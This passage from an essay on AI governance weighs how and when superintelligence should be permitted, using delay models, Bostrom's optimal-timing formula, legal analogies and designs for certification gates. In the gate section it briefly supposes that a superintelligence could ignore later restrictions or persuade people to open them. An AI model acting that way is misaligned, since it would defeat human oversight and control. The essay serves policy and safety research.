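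However, the reflection could end without a single answer if its rules allowed it. People might conclude that several kinds of society are equally good and divide the future among them, much as MacAskill imagines. It would be worse if people's reasoning deteriorated over time. One critic fears this because war and commerce punish false beliefs, and a society protected from both might reward ideas for being fun or fashionable.

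Delay can also continue indefinitely when the standard is clear. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose leaders expect a launch to bring 100 units of danger immediately and 150 units of benefit later, and they give half weight to anything that is not immediate. Launching now scores 75 − 100 = −25, but launching next year scores (150 − 100)/2 = 25. They postpone, and a year later they face the same figures and postpone again. Bostrom adds that delay can continue even if nobody is inconsistent. If leaders are always healthy enough to gain from waiting a few decades, each generation of them may have its own reason to delay.

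Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep superintelligence from being postponed forever, unless a single actor was dominant or an international body had broad discretion over timing. A treaty strong enough to stop everyone would therefore carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

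Strict conditions can also erode. The demand for broad consensus on heritable genome editing was missing from the next major report, and a later Congress could repeal the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. A default of "stop" may therefore last only until the people in charge change their minds, perhaps because of an economic crisis or a foreign rival, even if philosophy has made no progress.

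### When nobody outside can refuse

If no outside body can refuse permission, each builder decides how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. As a result, better safety techniques may not make humanity safer.

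The same could happen with philosophy. Suppose a company will build superintelligence once it believes the chance of a grave philosophical error has fallen to 10%. If philosophers bring the chance down from 20% to 10% in five years instead of ten, the company builds five years earlier and the risk at launch is still 10%.

"Whenever builders choose" also exaggerates the builders' freedom. Bostrom points out that if a leading company uses its lead for extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the least worried company may also decide for all the others. The date would then depend mostly on when the engineering worked.

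Outsiders could still stop a company for other reasons, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But they would not be looking for a mistaken theory of value, and once such a theory was locked in, it would be too late for punishment to help.

Premise 5 is therefore true if nobody can refuse in advance, but a default of "go" can still allow someone to refuse. Under the 1938 drug law, silence counted as permission, but the regulator could object before a company began selling a drug. A certifier with the same power could restrain builders if it had enough time and staff to finish its review.

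### How law handles vague standards

Judges apply vague standards every day. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterward whether a particular substance was hazardous. People who can't predict the court's decision may take too much care or too little.

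Precedent partly turns a standard into a rule. Once a court has ruled that a chemical is hazardous, everyone who uses it knows how the law treats it. A certifier of readiness could do the same by publishing its reasons. For example, it might rule that a developer can leave decision theory unsettled if its AI cannot make permanent agreements. The next applicant would then know what to do about the two copies.

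Kaplow thinks rules work best for common activities and standards for rare ones, because writing a detailed rule is worth the effort only if people will use it often. Requests to build superintelligence would be rare, which favors a standard but would also leave few precedents. The certifier could build up a record by ruling on weaker systems first. Kaplow also questions waiting for cases, since courts often set a precedent with little more information than people had decades earlier. Commissioning a study can be more efficient. A government could ask philosophers now which questions an applicant would have to answer.

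Vagueness can even make a standard harder to evade. Kaplow notes that people who want to evade a law, such as tax evaders, can see how to do so more easily when the law is very specific. A developer would likewise find it harder to design an application to get around a standard that left some room for judgment.

The burden of proof settles what happens when doubt remains. Courts have never agreed on a number for "reasonable doubt", but juries reach verdicts anyway, because the prosecution loses if it fails to persuade them. A law could put the same burden on developers. If wrongly approving superintelligence would be 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the certifier should approve once it is more than 99% confident that philosophy is ready. Nobody would have to meet the standard "plainly", contrary to what premise 2 assumes.

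A law can also name the judge and set a deadline. With a license, the ruling comes before the developer acts, so the developer doesn't have to guess how a court will later interpret the standard. Kaplow observes that the difference between rules and standards matters less in such cases.

These methods can produce verdicts from a vague standard, so premise 3 does not follow from vagueness alone. But they don't ensure that the verdicts are right, and no later test could expose a mistaken ruling on decision theory. An honest certifier might also stay below 99% confidence for centuries, and would then need a way to decide whether waiting was still worthwhile.

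### A stopping rule

The certifier could ask whether another year of work is worth the delay. It should wait another year as long as

(expected fall in the chance of disaster) × (loss from disaster) > (cost of a year's delay).

The "loss from disaster" is the difference in value between a disaster and a success. If it is 1,000 times the loss from a year's delay, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

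This rule depends on how fast people are making progress, not on how much they already understand. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% and another year would cut it by half a percentage point. Under the rule, builders should wait, because the benefit of the work is five times the harm of the delay. If the chance is 30% but another year would cut it by only 0.02 points, they should stop waiting, even though the danger is far greater.

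People who stop waiting may still decide not to build. If progress has stalled for good, they have to choose between building at the present level of risk and never building. Suppose that, compared with never building, success is worth 400 years of delay and disaster is as bad as 600 years of delay, so the total loss from disaster instead of success is 1,000 years. At a 30% chance of disaster, building has an expected value of 0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 600 = 100, so building is better. At 50% the value is −100, and people should never build. The break-even point is 40%. A permanent ban could therefore be right, but the reason would be that the danger was too great and nobody could reduce it, not that the standard was vague.

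The certifier should also look more than one year ahead, since philosophical progress may come in bursts. If nine years of work achieved nothing and the tenth cut the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, the ten years of waiting would lose 10 and save 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. But opponents of building could then extend the wait forever by saying that a breakthrough may be just ahead. The certifier could limit this by recording their forecasts and giving their later forecasts less weight each time a predicted breakthrough failed to arrive.

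The rule can require a long wait and still end it. Suppose a good outcome requires right answers to four independent questions, and the chance of getting each one wrong is 50% now and halves every ten years. The chance of getting all four right starts at 0.5⁴, or 6%, and rises to 32% after ten years, 59% after twenty and 77% after thirty. The second decade helps slightly more than the first, because getting one question right helps little while the others are still likely to be wrong. With a loss of 1,000, the wait should end after about 70 years, when the chance of disaster is about 1.5%.

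Nobody can measure these probabilities, so advocates and opponents of building would supply different numbers. Discovering a new problem might also raise the estimated danger, even though people could then try to avoid it. But the rule would at least make people argue about what another year would achieve. Opponents would have to say what work remained and how much it would help, and developers would have to explain why that work wasn't worth the wait.

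### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom has written the most detailed defense of fairly short delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and aging. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching now would therefore lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%, since 0.03 × 1,400 is about 40.

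Waiting may be better than launching now, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. He assumes an annual death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

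| Share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress favors launching early because waiting gains too little, and so does very fast progress because the work is soon done. In the model, never launching is best if the starting risk is extremely high and progress is negligible. Bostrom also considers discounting, risk aversion and improvements in the quality of life, which change the delays but seldom make them very long.

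The formula is a version of the stopping rule. When risk is low, waiting is justified under the formula only while a year of work cuts the chance of disaster by more than about 2.4 percentage points, because a year of waiting gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. On these figures, a disaster is only about 41 times as bad as a year's delay.

By contrast, Bostrom (2003) argued that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The table applies both views, and the earlier figure of 1,000, to the example with four questions. It treats a grave philosophical error as equivalent to extinction, though the two might not be equivalent.

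| Loss from disaster | Yearly cut in risk that justifies waiting | Wait in the four-question example | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 41 years of delay (people alive now) | 2.4 points at low risk | 26 years | 28% |
| 1,000 years of delay | 0.1 points | 70 years | 1.5% |
| 1 billion years of delay (everyone who might ever live) | 0.0000001 points | 270 years | 0.0000015% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of over 20 million, but the waits differ only by a factor of about ten, because the example assumes progress never slows. If progress did slow, someone who counted all future people would keep waiting for tiny improvements long after someone who counted only the living had stopped. Before applying the rule, the certifier would have to decide whether possible future people count, a question philosophers have not settled.

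Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not try to answer this question. It is limited to people alive now and to "mundane" considerations, leaving out noncausal decision theories, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. The short delays he arrives at therefore leave out many of the questions that worry Dai. In a note on the forum version, Bostrom says that an analysis based on minimizing existential risk might never get done, and that other factors matter to which timing is best overall.

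Häggström finds this restriction irresponsible. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that most people care about more than their own length and quality of life, and would be appalled if offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He also suspects that readers will take the calculations as a recommendation, while Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one point of view. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection. The reply was that this point of view may be one part of a more plausible ethical theory, and so is worth studying separately. A theorist can reasonably study one part, but a certifier has to consider all of them before giving a verdict.

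Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety work to advance fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. This is less clear for philosophy, since philosophers don't need a finished AI to study ethics or decision theory. The AI might speed up their work, but Dai has warned for years that AIs could be especially bad at philosophy. If Dai is right, a pause of a few months at the end would come too late to do much good.

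### Four designs for a gate

Bostrom says that letting companies build AGI only after they meet safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to write precisely enough. A government could reduce this difficulty by asking for less at each decision, or by changing what happens when nobody can decide.

#### Separate gates

Training a superintelligence, letting it make permanent agreements, creating billions of digital minds and settling other star systems are separate decisions that depend on different parts of philosophy. A law could give each decision its own requirements, so that disagreement about one philosophical question wouldn't block decisions that don't depend on it. A developer might be allowed to train an AI before decision theory is settled, as long as the AI couldn't make permanent agreements. Permission to create digital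 minds could wait until consciousness is better understood.

The first gate is the weak point. The later gates would matter only if humans could still enforce them, and a superintelligence might be able to ignore them or persuade people to open them. The certifier would have to be confident of its control over the AI before allowing anyone to build it. Without that confidence, approving the first gate would in effect mean approving the later ones too.

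#### Expiry dates with renewal votes

A legislature could ban superintelligence for five years at a time. The ban would lapse unless members voted to renew it, so indecision alone could not keep it in place. Members would also have to defend each renewal in public. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

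A vote could still have little to do with philosophy. Congress has renewed its block on heritable genome editing trials year after year in spending laws. It let the 1994 assault weapons ban lapse in 2004 without first establishing that the weapons had become less dangerous. If each renewal of a five-year ban had an 80% chance of passing, the ban would last 25 years on average, regardless of what philosophers had learned. Chips and algorithms might also improve during the ban, and Bostrom warns that AI could advance explosively once the ban ended.

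#### Staged permission

Drug companies test a new drug on a few people before testing it on thousands. A certifier could likewise permit slightly stronger systems, study how they reason, and then decide on the next step. Each ruling would set a precedent, and the certifier could withdraw permission while the systems were still weak enough to control.

Bostrom models a similar policy in which the launch date depends on test results. In his model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its actual chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance stayed the same, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time. A system with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. So the tests would catch terrible systems but wouldn't reliably separate moderately dangerous ones from safer ones. Philosophers don't have a test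 even this good for mistaken theories of value.

Small steps can also add up to a large one. A certifier that accepted any step adding less than one percentage point of risk could approve twenty steps of 0.9 points each, accepting 18 points in total. It could limit the total, but it would still have to notice when the next step would be irreversible.

#### A veto for dissenters

Giving each person a veto would protect those who expect the majority to make a terrible mistake. But Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he might find excessive. He thinks builders should have the informed consent of a solid majority of humanity.

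A much smaller group could have the same effect. If an assembly had 100 members and each had an independent 2% chance of objecting to any proposal, at least one member would object to about 87% of proposals. If blocking a proposal took five objections, only about 5% would be blocked. A higher threshold makes a permanent block less likely, but it also makes overruling the one person who has noticed a real problem easier.

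The veto could instead only delay superintelligence. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop the House of Commons from passing them. Dissenters could have a similar power to impose a delay of, say, two years if they named the philosophical problem that worried them and said what work might resolve it. Builders would have to heed the delay, but dissenters could not make it permanent. A majority determined to build could still wait out the two years, and the delay would help only if somebody used it to work on the problem.
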